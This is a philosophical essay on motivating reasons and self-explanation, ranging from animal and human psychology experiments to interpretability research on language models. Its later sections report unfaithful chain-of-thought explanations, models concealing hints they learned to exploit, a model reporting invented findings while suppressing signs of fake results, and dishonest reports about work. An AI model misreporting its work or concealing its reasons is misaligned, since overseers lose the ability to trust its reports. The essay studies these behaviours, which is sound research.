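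The first condition excludes conditioned responses. An animal that has often received food in a certain place will salivate there, even if experimenters withhold the food whenever it salivates. Rats likewise keep approaching the place where food usually arrives even when approaching stops it from arriving. But a rat that has learned to press a lever for food presses less once pressing no longer produces food. Hurley takes these results from Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, who argued in 1993 that a response is an intentional action only if it depends both on what the animal wants and on what it has learned about how to get it.

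By this standard, neither the knee-jerk reflex nor salivation is done for a reason, but pressing the lever may be. The lever presses are inflexible in another way, however. If researchers make sugar unattractive to rats by associating it with nausea, the rats immediately approach the feeding place less, but they don't press the lever less until they have come into contact with the sugar again. So an action can depend on an animal's ends without depending on everything the animal has, in some sense, already learned about them.

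We can ask the same questions about the cat. If its head would turn towards a rustle even when turning always made it miss a meal, the movement is like salivation. When the cat goes round to the right to avoid the neighbour's dog, and would take another route if the dog were elsewhere, its behaviour is more like pressing the lever.

Hurley does not think holism alone is enough for acting for reasons, because even a thermostat has a simple form of it. It responds to the same temperature differently when someone changes the setting. She thinks it does not act for reasons because its dispositions do not settle whether it is pursuing one target badly or another target well. An animal's control systems are more complex, and evolution has given them functions, so there is something they are supposed to do. Hurley is inclined to think that this makes genuine mistakes possible, but admits that she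 has no decisive argument. But thermostats also have functions, which come from their makers. If a thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps the room at 15, we say it is faulty. Her account must therefore rely heavily on complexity to distinguish animals from thermostats, and she does not say how much complexity is enough.

Her more original claim is that an agent can have reasons in one context that it cannot use in another. She imagines a monkey that sees A dominate B and B dominate C, works out that A dominates C, and uses this information in pursuing various goals. The same monkey might be unable to make a similar inference about which trees have more fruit. Hurley argues that such a monkey would have reasons for what it did among other monkeys, although it could not generalise its reasoning to trees.

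An experiment by Sarah Boysen illustrates the idea. A chimpanzee named Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee got the sweets in that dish, and Sheba got those in the other. She kept pointing to the dish with more sweets, so she kept getting fewer. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals that Sheba had already learned, Sheba immediately began pointing to the smaller numeral. When Boysen brought back the sweets, Sheba again pointed to the dish with more.

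Hurley thinks a later experiment counts against the possibility that Sheba understood the rule all along but couldn't stop herself from pointing at the bigger pile. Five chimpanzees had to choose between sweets in one dish and a numeral in the other. Three did as well as they did with two numerals, although real sweets should be harder to resist when the alternative is only a symbol. The other two performed at chance. With so few animals, the result is suggestive at best, and Hurley does not rest her argument on it.

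Another worry is that attributing reasons to rats and chimpanzees may only be a convenient way to make sense of them. *Folk Psychology Under Stress* (2003), a reply to Hurley's paper, observes that her framework is a refined version of everyday psychology, and that philosophers dispute how far its categories are meant to describe the mind's causal organisation. Hurley denies that a correct interpretation has to mirror the layout of the brain. But if a motivating reason has to cause an action in the right way, an interpretation that made sense of the behaviour without fitting its causes would not be enough. The lever experiments help here because they alter what the rat has learned about the lever and record whether its behaviour changes.

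Hurley does not require reasons to be conscious, so the visual information might have been D.B.'s own reason for saying "X". On her view, whether it was depends on how that information combined with his aims. Suppose the experimenter had asked him to name the *wrong* figure, and he said "O" when an X appeared. The information would then have guided his answer in light of his aim. But he might have done this by waiting for a letter to come to mind and then saying the other one. In that case, his reason would be that "X" had come to mind, and the visual information would only have caused the letter to come to mind.

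### Huckleberry Finn

Someone who has all the concepts he needs may still be wrong about why he acts. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in, because he thinks helping him is stealing from Jim's owner. When slave-catchers approach, Huck lies to protect Jim, then reproaches himself for doing wrong. In a 1974 essay, Jonathan Bennett described this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. He noted that the principles and arguments all supported the bad morality, and that an unreasoned emotional pull moved Huck to protect Jim.

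Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck acts for a good moral reason. On the raft he has come to see Jim as a person much like himself, and he protects Jim because of this, although he could not say so. If she is right, people can act for reasons that they do not recognise as reasons and that conflict with their considered judgement. A defender of the taking condition could reply that Huck tacitly takes Jim's humanity to support protecting him. But everything Huck says is evidence against this. The only evidence for it is that he protected Jim, so it cannot explain why protecting Jim counts as acting for a reason.

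Arpaly later developed her view with Timothy Schroeder. On their account, described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *In Praise of Desire*, to act for a reason is to act on an intrinsic desire, a desire for something for its own sake. They suggest that Huck wants everyone to be treated with respect. If he only wanted never to hand over a friend, they would not praise him, because he would also have shielded a friend who was planning something dreadful. Huck could not tell us which of these desires moved him, so we would learn more by finding out whether he would have protected a runaway he had never met.

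In 2012 Arpaly and Schroeder also argued against the view that what makes an action one done for a reason is that the agent deliberated about it:

1. Deliberating is itself something people do voluntarily, for instance when they decide to go through their options.
2. People do voluntary things for reasons.
3. If every action done for a reason had to come from deliberation, each act of deliberation would have to come from an earlier one, without end.
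4. So people must be able to do some things for reasons without having deliberated about them.

They direct similar arguments against views that appeal to merely possible deliberation. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the regress argument "somewhat inconclusive" because opponents have various defences. They could reply, for example, that much deliberation begins when a question simply occurs to someone, so it is not voluntary in the relevant sense. The argument works against the view that every action done for a reason follows a decision to deliberate. It is less effective against McDowell, because the ability to step back from a reason is not an action, and someone can have this ability without using it.

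Arpaly and Schroeder's account excludes the kick, since no desire produces it. Salivation is harder to exclude, because a hungry dog's desire for food may well make it salivate more. But the experiment with cancelled food shows that the dog does not salivate in order to get food. Arpaly and Schroeder therefore need their further requirement that the desire cause the action in virtue of making it rational, which is the same "right way" that Davidson could not define.

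The rat at its lever can meet their condition, because they identify desire with the working of the brain's reward system, which humans share with many other animals, and this does not require the rat to think about its reasons. The permissive and demanding accounts therefore agree about reflexes and salivation but disagree about lever pressing. The permissive accounts seem better here, given how the rats adjust when the lever's effects change. A description that mentions only causes would leave out the fact that the rats press because pressing gets them food.

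### When people misstate what moved them

A pianist who can't describe how she plays a tune can still play it and say "like this", an answer Drayson discusses in connection with practical knowledge. Cases where people readily give reasons for their actions but seem to be mistaken about them are more puzzling. For example, Drayson mentions people who sincerely defend an anti-racist view but behave in ways that a racist belief would best explain.

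In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which people misidentified the causes of their own behavior, and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. They proposed that people explain their actions using general ideas about what plausibly causes what. Researchers have since raised a related worry about language models, whose explanations can leave out what influenced their answers.

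In the most famous of these experiments, passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They tended to choose pairs further to the right, an effect that PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* says the researchers discovered by accident. A fuller report in 1978 gave the shares, from left to right, as 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

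The position of the stockings was only a cause of the shoppers' choices, not their reason for them. The shoppers were trying to pick the best pair, and hardly anyone thinks that being on the right makes stockings better. Whether a shopper also had a reason depends on how the position affected her choice. Perhaps by the time she reached the last pair, the knit seemed finer to her, and she chose that pair for that reason. "The knit is finer" would then be her motivating reason, even though it was false, just as the man's reason for crossing the street was false. Alternatively, she may have picked a pair more or less at random and thought of the knit only when someone asked her to explain. In that case she had a reason to choose some pair, because the researchers had asked her to, but no reason to choose that one.

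Ben Newell and David Shanks were more critical of such evidence in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014). They argued that, for a fair test, researchers must ask people about the information that actually guided their decision, as soon as possible and in conditions that help them remember it. The stockings study falls short on the first requirement. Shoppers probably inspected the pairs from left to right, comparing each with the one before, and may have tended to prefer the later one when they found no difference. Position would then have affected the choice only indirectly, through the order of comparison. A shopper who denied that she had chosen by position would have been right about how she chose, even though she did not know all the effects of choosing that way.

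The preference for the right-hand end is also not general. In a 2015 review of position effects, Maya Bar-Hillel noted that people taking a product from a supermarket shelf tend to favour the middle. This does not affect the finding that people overlook an influence of position, but it makes the four-to-one ratio a poor guide to how strong that influence usually is.

Other experiments that Nisbett and Wilson discuss are easier to interpret. Students who had memorised word pairs including "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the words they were meant to prompt from 10 to 20 per cent. The students explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that they liked the box. The word pairs helped bring Tide to mind but were not a reason to name it. The students had been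 asked for a detergent, and any that came to mind would do.

In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both at once. When they were stuck, he brushed against one cord and set it swinging. Many then tied a weight to a cord and swung it towards the other, usually within a minute, but few mentioned his hint. They could state their reason for swinging the cord, which was that it would bring the end within reach, but they could not report how they had come to think of it. So a person can be right about why she acted on an idea without knowing what caused the idea.

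Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues devised a way to catch people giving a reason that could not have been theirs. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), they showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked the participant to explain the choice. People noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 switches at the time. The figure was still no more than 26 per cent when the researchers included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. The researchers called this failure to notice choice blindness.

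People's explanations for switched faces were about as detailed and confident as their explanations for faces they had chosen. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had picked wore none, so earrings cannot have been his reason for picking her. He may have had a different reason, such as her smile, and lost track of it when he saw the other face. Or he may have found her more attractive, but not because of any particular feature. The experiment does not distinguish these possibilities. It also does not show that every explanation was invented. Someone who said "she looked kind" may have been giving the reason for their original choice, if it happened to fit both faces. A few people even described the face they had chosen while holding the other one.

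The effect found with photographs also occurs with jam and tea. In 2010 Hall, Johansson and colleagues set up a tasting stall in a supermarket and let shoppers choose between two jams or two teas. They then secretly switched the two and asked the shoppers to try their choice again and explain it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even with tastes as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

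By Newell and Shanks's standards, these tests measure whether people remember and check what they chose, more than whether they knew their reason when choosing. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues came closer to testing knowledge of reasons in 2013, when they repeated the experiment with faces. For some choices, an expert interviewer first helped the person recall in detail how she had made her decision. With this help, people detected the switch in 80 per cent of cases. The interview may have improved their memory of the face as well as their knowledge of their reasons, so the result does not prove that they had known their reasons all along. But given this result, it is risky to conclude from a poor answer to a quick question that someone acted for no reason, or for a reason she could never have stated.

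## What do language models leave out when they explain themselves?

In the choice-blindness experiments, researchers could tell that some explanations were mistaken because they knew which photograph each person had picked. Researchers who study language models can check explanations more directly. They can record a network's activity while it produces an answer, alter part of that activity and run the same question again. They can compare the model's account of how it reached the answer with some of what happened. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the behaviour.

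A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adds one token at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text through many layers of computation. Its state at each layer is a long list of numbers called an activation. Many recent models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is output, like the answer, so it may omit much of what happens in the layers.

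### Finding a feature and testing it

A single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, patterns of activity that each track some property. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. Their method has four steps:

1. They train a second network to imitate the model's layers of neurons using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time.
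2. They look at the passages of text that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "Texas".
3. For a particular prompt, they trace which features strengthen or weaken others on the way to the answer.
4. They suppress or replace some of these features in the original model, to see whether its answer changes as the tracing predicts.

For example, when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered "Austin". The tracing suggested that it used Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

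The last step is essential because the imitation is imperfect and may contain pathways that the original model lacks. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the altered features still belong to the imitation. But the answer comes from the original model, so a badly mistaken account would tend to predict changes that do not occur. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from those successes.

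### How a model adds 36 and 59

One of those cases is the sum 36 + 59. The researchers found that the model computes it along two pathways at once. One pathway estimates the size of the sum. Its features represent that one number is near 36 and the other near 60, and then that the sum is near 92. The other pathway computes only the last digit. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

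The researchers then gave the model the sum in conversation and asked how it had got its answer. Its explanation followed the method taught in schools: it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers traced the answer it had given in that conversation and found the same features as before, so the conversational setting had not made it switch to the school method.

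The model's account is partly right, because the network does use a memorised fact about 6 and 9, but it leaves out the rough estimate and describes carrying instead. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this is because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted the network until it produced correct sums, whatever method it used. The model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, which describe carrying. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour.

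The question "how did you get that?" asks for the most demanding kind of report, one on one's own states and what they caused. The model failed this test, at least when asked briefly and once. But the states it failed to report also play a role in some other inferences. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. One is a table of astronomical observations, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. Another is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

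The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. When it is given (4 + 5) × 3, features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering "9". But if other features indicate that there is more to calculate, the 9 also feeds into the multiplication, and the model answers 27.

In all these cases, the feature combines with information about journals or star tables only to help the model add, which is a narrower range of uses than a belief has. In this respect, the feature is like the tacit knowledge of a language that Evans described, which is used only for speaking and understanding.

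### Influences that go unmentioned

Researchers can also test an explanation without looking inside the network, by changing the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), with GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude. In one condition, the prompt began with worked examples whose correct answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. These changes reduced accuracy by as much as 36 per cent on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read that supported the biased answers, only one mentioned the bias.

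The explanations were often inventive. One question asked whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the biased examples, a model correctly said that it was, since "the eighteen" refers to the eighteen-yard box. When all the examples had the answer A and option A was "implausible", the model said that the phrase probably came from American football or golf.

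In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two newer models trained to write long chains of thought, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. Others looked improper, such as a message saying someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. The researchers counted only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and corrected for switches likely to occur by chance. On average, Claude's chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and R1's in 39 per cent.

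Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they left the hint out, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Further training on getting answers right made the model mention hints more often at first, but this soon levelled off. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six training set-ups they mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time.

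These studies measure whether a model volunteers that something influenced it, which doesn't show whether it could have said so if asked. The hint is in the prompt, so the model could presumably repeat it on request, but that would be a report on the world. The model was not asked in the main experiments whether the hint had changed its answer. By the standard that Newell and Shanks set for studies of people, the results are therefore weak evidence about what models are able to report, though they are much better evidence about how far we can rely on a chain of thought to be complete.

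In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful explanations in response to ordinary questions, without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", repeating each question several times in separate conversations. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong at least once. If a model tends to answer yes to one kind of question, and its written reasoning keeps supporting yes, that reasoning probably does not explain the answers. Sometimes a model stated different facts about the same thing in the two conversations, each time supporting the answer it gave.

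The rates were far lower than in the studies with hints. GPT-4o-mini showed the pattern on 13 per cent of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7 per cent, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 0.04 per cent when it wrote a chain of thought. Chen and colleagues found that the last two models did not mention most of the hints that had swayed them.

These findings are compatible because their percentages have different denominators. Suppose a leaning towards yes changes a model's answers to five of 1,000 pairs of questions, and the model never mentions this leaning. Arcuschin and colleagues would report a rate of 0.5 per cent, since they divide by all the pairs. Chen and colleagues would report that the model omitted the influence 100 per cent of the time, because they divide only by the answers it changed. A low rate on ordinary questions may therefore mean that a model is rarely influenced,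 rather than that it usually mentions the influence when there is one.

The methods also differ in what they can detect. Chen and colleagues planted the influence themselves, so they knew what it was, and they chose hints that would often affect the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues could only detect influences that led to contradictory answers. If training had led a model to overestimate the length of one river, it would answer both questions about that river consistently, and its written reasoning could leave out the source of the error without being counted. Some contradictions may also be simple errors, in which the model recalled different figures on different occasions and reasoned correctly from each. Asking each question repeatedly makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

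### Can a model detect its own states?

Some researchers have asked models directly about their internal states. To check the answers, Jack Lindsey put known states into the network in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the model's activity associated with a concept, for example by comparing its activity on text in capital letters with its activity on the same text in lower case. He then added this pattern to the network during an unrelated conversation, told the model that he might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at this task, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, and only when the injection was neither too weak nor too strong. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

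The absence of false alarms matters because a model that often claimed to notice something would sometimes be right by luck. The order of events also matters, because an injected concept tends to make a model use the corresponding word, and the model could then infer from its own text that something was affecting it. In the successful trials, the model said it had detected a thought before it had written anything about the concept. The experiment therefore measures how well a model can report its own states, but not how well it can say what those states caused. Even the best model missed most injections, so the ability to report them is unreliable.

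In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues came closer to testing whether models can explain what causes their answers. They trained models to describe what information a feature carries, to predict how an answer would change if someone altered an internal activation, and to say which parts of a prompt an answer had depended on. They used existing methods for studying networks to get the correct descriptions. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models gave fairly good answers about new cases. A model generally explained itself better than another model could explain it, even when the other was more capable.

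This last result suggests that a model has some access to its own states that others lack, but it may just be easier for a network to learn to read activity in its own format. The study shows that training can make some states reportable, not that a model could report them before training. This fits the explanation of the addition case, since ordinary training had not rewarded the model for describing its own arithmetic accurately.

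### States a model can put into words

None of these studies compared what a model can report with what it can use in reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured both in the same networks, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took their hypothesis from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They studied access in Block's functional sense and took no position on whether models have experiences.

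To find the states that a model is poised to put into words, the researchers measured how a small change at each layer affects what the model goes on to write. They averaged this effect over different places in a thousand texts:

*J*(ℓ) = E[∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(ℓ)]

Here *h*(ℓ) is the model's activation at layer ℓ, *h*(final) is its last-layer activation at the same point in the text or later, and E is the average. The researchers use *J*(ℓ) to work out a pattern of activity for each word in the model's vocabulary. When that pattern is present, the model is more disposed to produce the word, now or later. The averaging excludes patterns that lead to the word only in some special context. The researchers call the combinations of a few of the patterns that remain the J-space.

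The researchers confirmed that these patterns affect what the model reports. When they asked it to think of a sport and name it, the pattern for soccer was active just before it answered "Soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in activity. Yet swapping that part between concepts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

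Since the researchers defined the J-space by its effect on words, we would expect it to be connected with report. More surprisingly, the model also reasons with these states when its output doesn't mention them. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model activates the pattern for "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70 per cent of the time.

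The researchers also tested the inferential reach of these states. In sentences about France's capital, language and continent, they replaced the pattern for France with the one for China, and the model completed each sentence correctly for China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best with countries and badly with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the patterns for number words may not match the states it uses to calculate.

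### What lies outside the J-space

Other information guides behaviour without passing through the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. The pattern for "Spanish" was active in all these tasks, but it affected only the model's reports and its answers to questions that required further inference.

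In another test, the model continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length. To break its own lines in the right place, it had to track how many characters they contained. While it did this, no number was active in the J-space, and swapping the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change where it broke the lines. But when the researchers asked how long a line was, the number appeared in the J-space and the model answered "46". With the patterns swapped, it answered "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from F to S.

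This result is hard to classify. The model can report the length of a line and reason from it, whereas D.F. could use the angle of the slot only for movement. But the line break and the report apparently depend on different activity, because altering the activity behind the report leaves the line break unchanged. The same information seems to occur in two forms, and the model produces the reportable form only when a task calls for it. The experiment therefore suggests that the state guiding the line break is not itself available to reasoning, although its content is available when the model is asked the right question.

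The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each point in the text. With the most extensive suppression, the model answered almost none of the questions that needed a silent intermediate step. It became much worse at summarising, translating and writing sonnets, but could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a text was positive or negative and find answers in a passage. It also did much better at mathematics when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally. The results are more mixed than Anthropic suggests when it writes, in its summary of the research, that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". It is not obvious in advance which tasks the model will still be able to do.

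Gurnee and colleagues call the surviving tasks automatic, but acknowledge that they cannot predict for every task whether it will need the J-space. They suggest that independence from the J-space could define what is automatic in a model, which would make it trivially true that automatic tasks bypass it. Their method also finds only concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses in a single token, so the model may still be able to use several words to describe a state outside the measured J-space. This is less of a problem for the tests on languages and line lengths, because the relevant words were in the vocabulary.

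A model can also leave out things it is poised to say. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent research and received false results that the testers had written. It ignored them and reported invented findings, without mentioning that anything was wrong. While it was reading the results, the patterns for "fake", "injection" and "fraud" were among the strongest in the J-space. This omission differs from the one in the addition case because the model had a state of the kind it can report and did not report it. But the active words do not show how the model connected them, so they are not enough to conclude that it had judged the results to be fake.

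A training experiment gives further evidence that what a model is disposed to say affects what it does even when it doesn't say it. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They then tested it without interruptions on tasks that required it to report on work that included an invented software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they suppressed the patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honestly", the score rose to 0.22, but suppressing them in the model without this training made no difference. On another test of deception, suppressing such patterns reversed only part of the improvement.

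### Reading a state from outside

The J-space method produces a list of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) developed a method that produces whole descriptions in English, called natural language autoencoders. As Šekrst and Geld explain, it uses two modified copies of the model. One receives an activation and writes a short description. The other reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. The researchers train the pair to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, and measure success by the share of variation that it recovers:

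1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction, and *h̄* is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For three Claude models, the method scored between about 0.6 and 0.8.

Some of the descriptions concern influences that the models did not mention. In one case, a model ignored the output of a tool the researchers had rigged and repeated an answer it had given earlier. The descriptions said it was relying on the earlier answer, and the researchers confirmed this by tracing its features. In another case, when a model was partway through a rhyming couplet, the description said it intended to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, computed how this would alter the reconstructed activation, and altered the model's own activation accordingly. The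 model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction does not show that the description is true. A description may say that a state occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough to identify the state, in which case removing the claim about softening bad news would not make the reconstruction less accurate. A false account of what the state does would also score well if its wording led to a similar activation. Similarly, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first indicates how Texas helps the model get from Dallas to Austin.

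They support the objection with a test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who removed individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more than removing false ones, which seems to favour the method. But removing false claims related to the text worsened it more than removing unrelated false claims, as we would expect if the score depends on closeness to the right activation and not on truth. All the claims were also about the text the model had read, not about what the model was doing with that text. The proportion of invented details did not fall during training.

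A defender could reply that the edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" changed what the model wrote, so the descriptions must capture something that guides behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but say the evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction. They add that an intervention may not fully settle how to describe the state. When the researchers edited a description so that even numbers incurred a penalty instead of earning a reward, the model's choices changed accordingly. This shows that the state affects the choice, but not whether it is a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to produce certain numbers.

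The objection shows that we should not treat the score as a test of explanations. We can still use the descriptions to decide what to test, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend. But Šekrst and Geld rightly point out that independent tests are hardest to find where the descriptions would be most useful, for example when a model may be pursuing a hidden aim.

Even a perfect description would show only that another network, trained for the purpose, can extract information from a state, not that the state was available to the model in any of the three senses. In his account of hearing, Evans similarly distinguished between what an observer can learn from the input to the ears and what that input signifies for the animal.

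### Reporting a wall and walking into it

A model may also correctly report a fact about its surroundings and then act against it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an open model, gpt-oss-20b, in a simple maze game. The model gets a text map of a small maze and has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it writes a chain of thought and moves left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions and separately asked the model about the same positions, for example whether the square to the left was a wall.

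In three decisions that the researchers examined closely, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported that the way was blocked. This report was about the world, not the model's own states. It shows that the model could get the answer from the plan when asked, but not that it had registered the wall when it chose its move, because, as the researchers note, each question started a fresh pass through the network. Another result makes this worry more serious. In 15 positions, the model's reports about neighbouring walls were always right, but the researchers could not recover the same facts as reliably from its activity during the original decision.

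They also calculated a "belief-action gap" for each decision. They used the model's activity to estimate where it believed it was, and its choices to estimate how much it valued each position. The gap is the value it lost, given the estimated belief, by not making the best available move. The average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move at once to 0.268 when it could reason first. But the estimated values predicted only 29 per cent of its immediate moves in new positions, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four moves. The larger gap for immediate moves may therefore reflect a poor estimate of the model's values rather than a failure to act on its beliefs.

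The experiments on the chain of thought are more informative. The researchers stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Typically, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions, they could also identify a sentence in which the model appeared to announce its decision. The preference had almost always become stable before this sentence, typically about 500 tokens earlier.

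The written reasoning still strongly affects what the model does, although it can leave out other influences and state a decision only some time after the model has reached it. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to that move if it did not yet strongly favour the move it would otherwise have made. Even when it very strongly favoured its original move, it switched 62.5 per cent of the time. Neutral sentences changed its preference in fewer than 10 per cent of cases.

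Direct changes to the model's activity had much less effect. The researchers chose a stretch of activity near the end of the reasoning that predicted quite well how settled the choice was. Adding a pattern associated with a different move produced that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than adding a random pattern of the same size. Replacing the whole stretch with activity from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8 per cent of cases. The activity may still play a part in the choice, since changes elsewhere in the network might have worked better. The weak results are also less surprising given that the activity predicted how settled the choice was rather than which move the model would make.

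## Do such models have reasons?

A model's explanation is incomplete when it leaves out something that affected its answer, but the missing factor may not have been a reason. Huckleberry Finn had a reason for protecting Jim but could not state it. The shoppers who denied that an item's position had influenced them also left something out, but position was only a cause of their choice. Someone explaining why she turned left at the church leaves out the cells in her visual cortex, and that is not a fault in her explanation. To tell which case a model's omission resembles, we have to look at what the omitted state does.

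Two experiments on models make good test cases. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using features for the rough size of the sum and for its last digit, then said that it had carried the 1. In the other, a hint such as a professor's opinion changed a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, but its chain of thought did not mention the hint. Evans, Stich, McDowell, Peacocke, Hurley, and Arpaly and Schroeder developed their accounts for people and animals, so the verdicts here are new applications of those accounts, which these philosophers might dispute. Butlin (2022), however, has already applied Dretske's conditions to trained networks in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*.

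### From an active feature to a belief

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions into one about internal representations and one about dispositions to act. Features are evidence about internal representations, but a feature alone doesn't amount to a belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a model, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The model's attitude to what it represents also matters, because believing that lenders often refuse loans to a certain group is different from having this as a goal.

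Chalmers therefore wants researchers to build a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes to whole propositions. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move will probably win, and the goal of making that move. Researchers could add reason logging, which would link an earlier attitude to a later one when the earlier one played a substantial role in forming it. They could also add mechanism logging, which would record the internal processes that formed the attitudes.

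A log of the hint case might contain the judgements that the professor favours C, that he is usually right and that C is therefore correct, or it might contain only the first judgement, followed by the output "C". Researchers have found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers notes that one can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may mark a disposition rather than a thought. Similarly, a hint could trigger a disposition to agree without the model treating anyone's opinion as evidence.

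Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give four conditions for a state inside a model to count as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The state should be accurate about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs. It should be coherent, giving the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should be uniform, marking truth in the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers. And the model should use it in deciding what to output.

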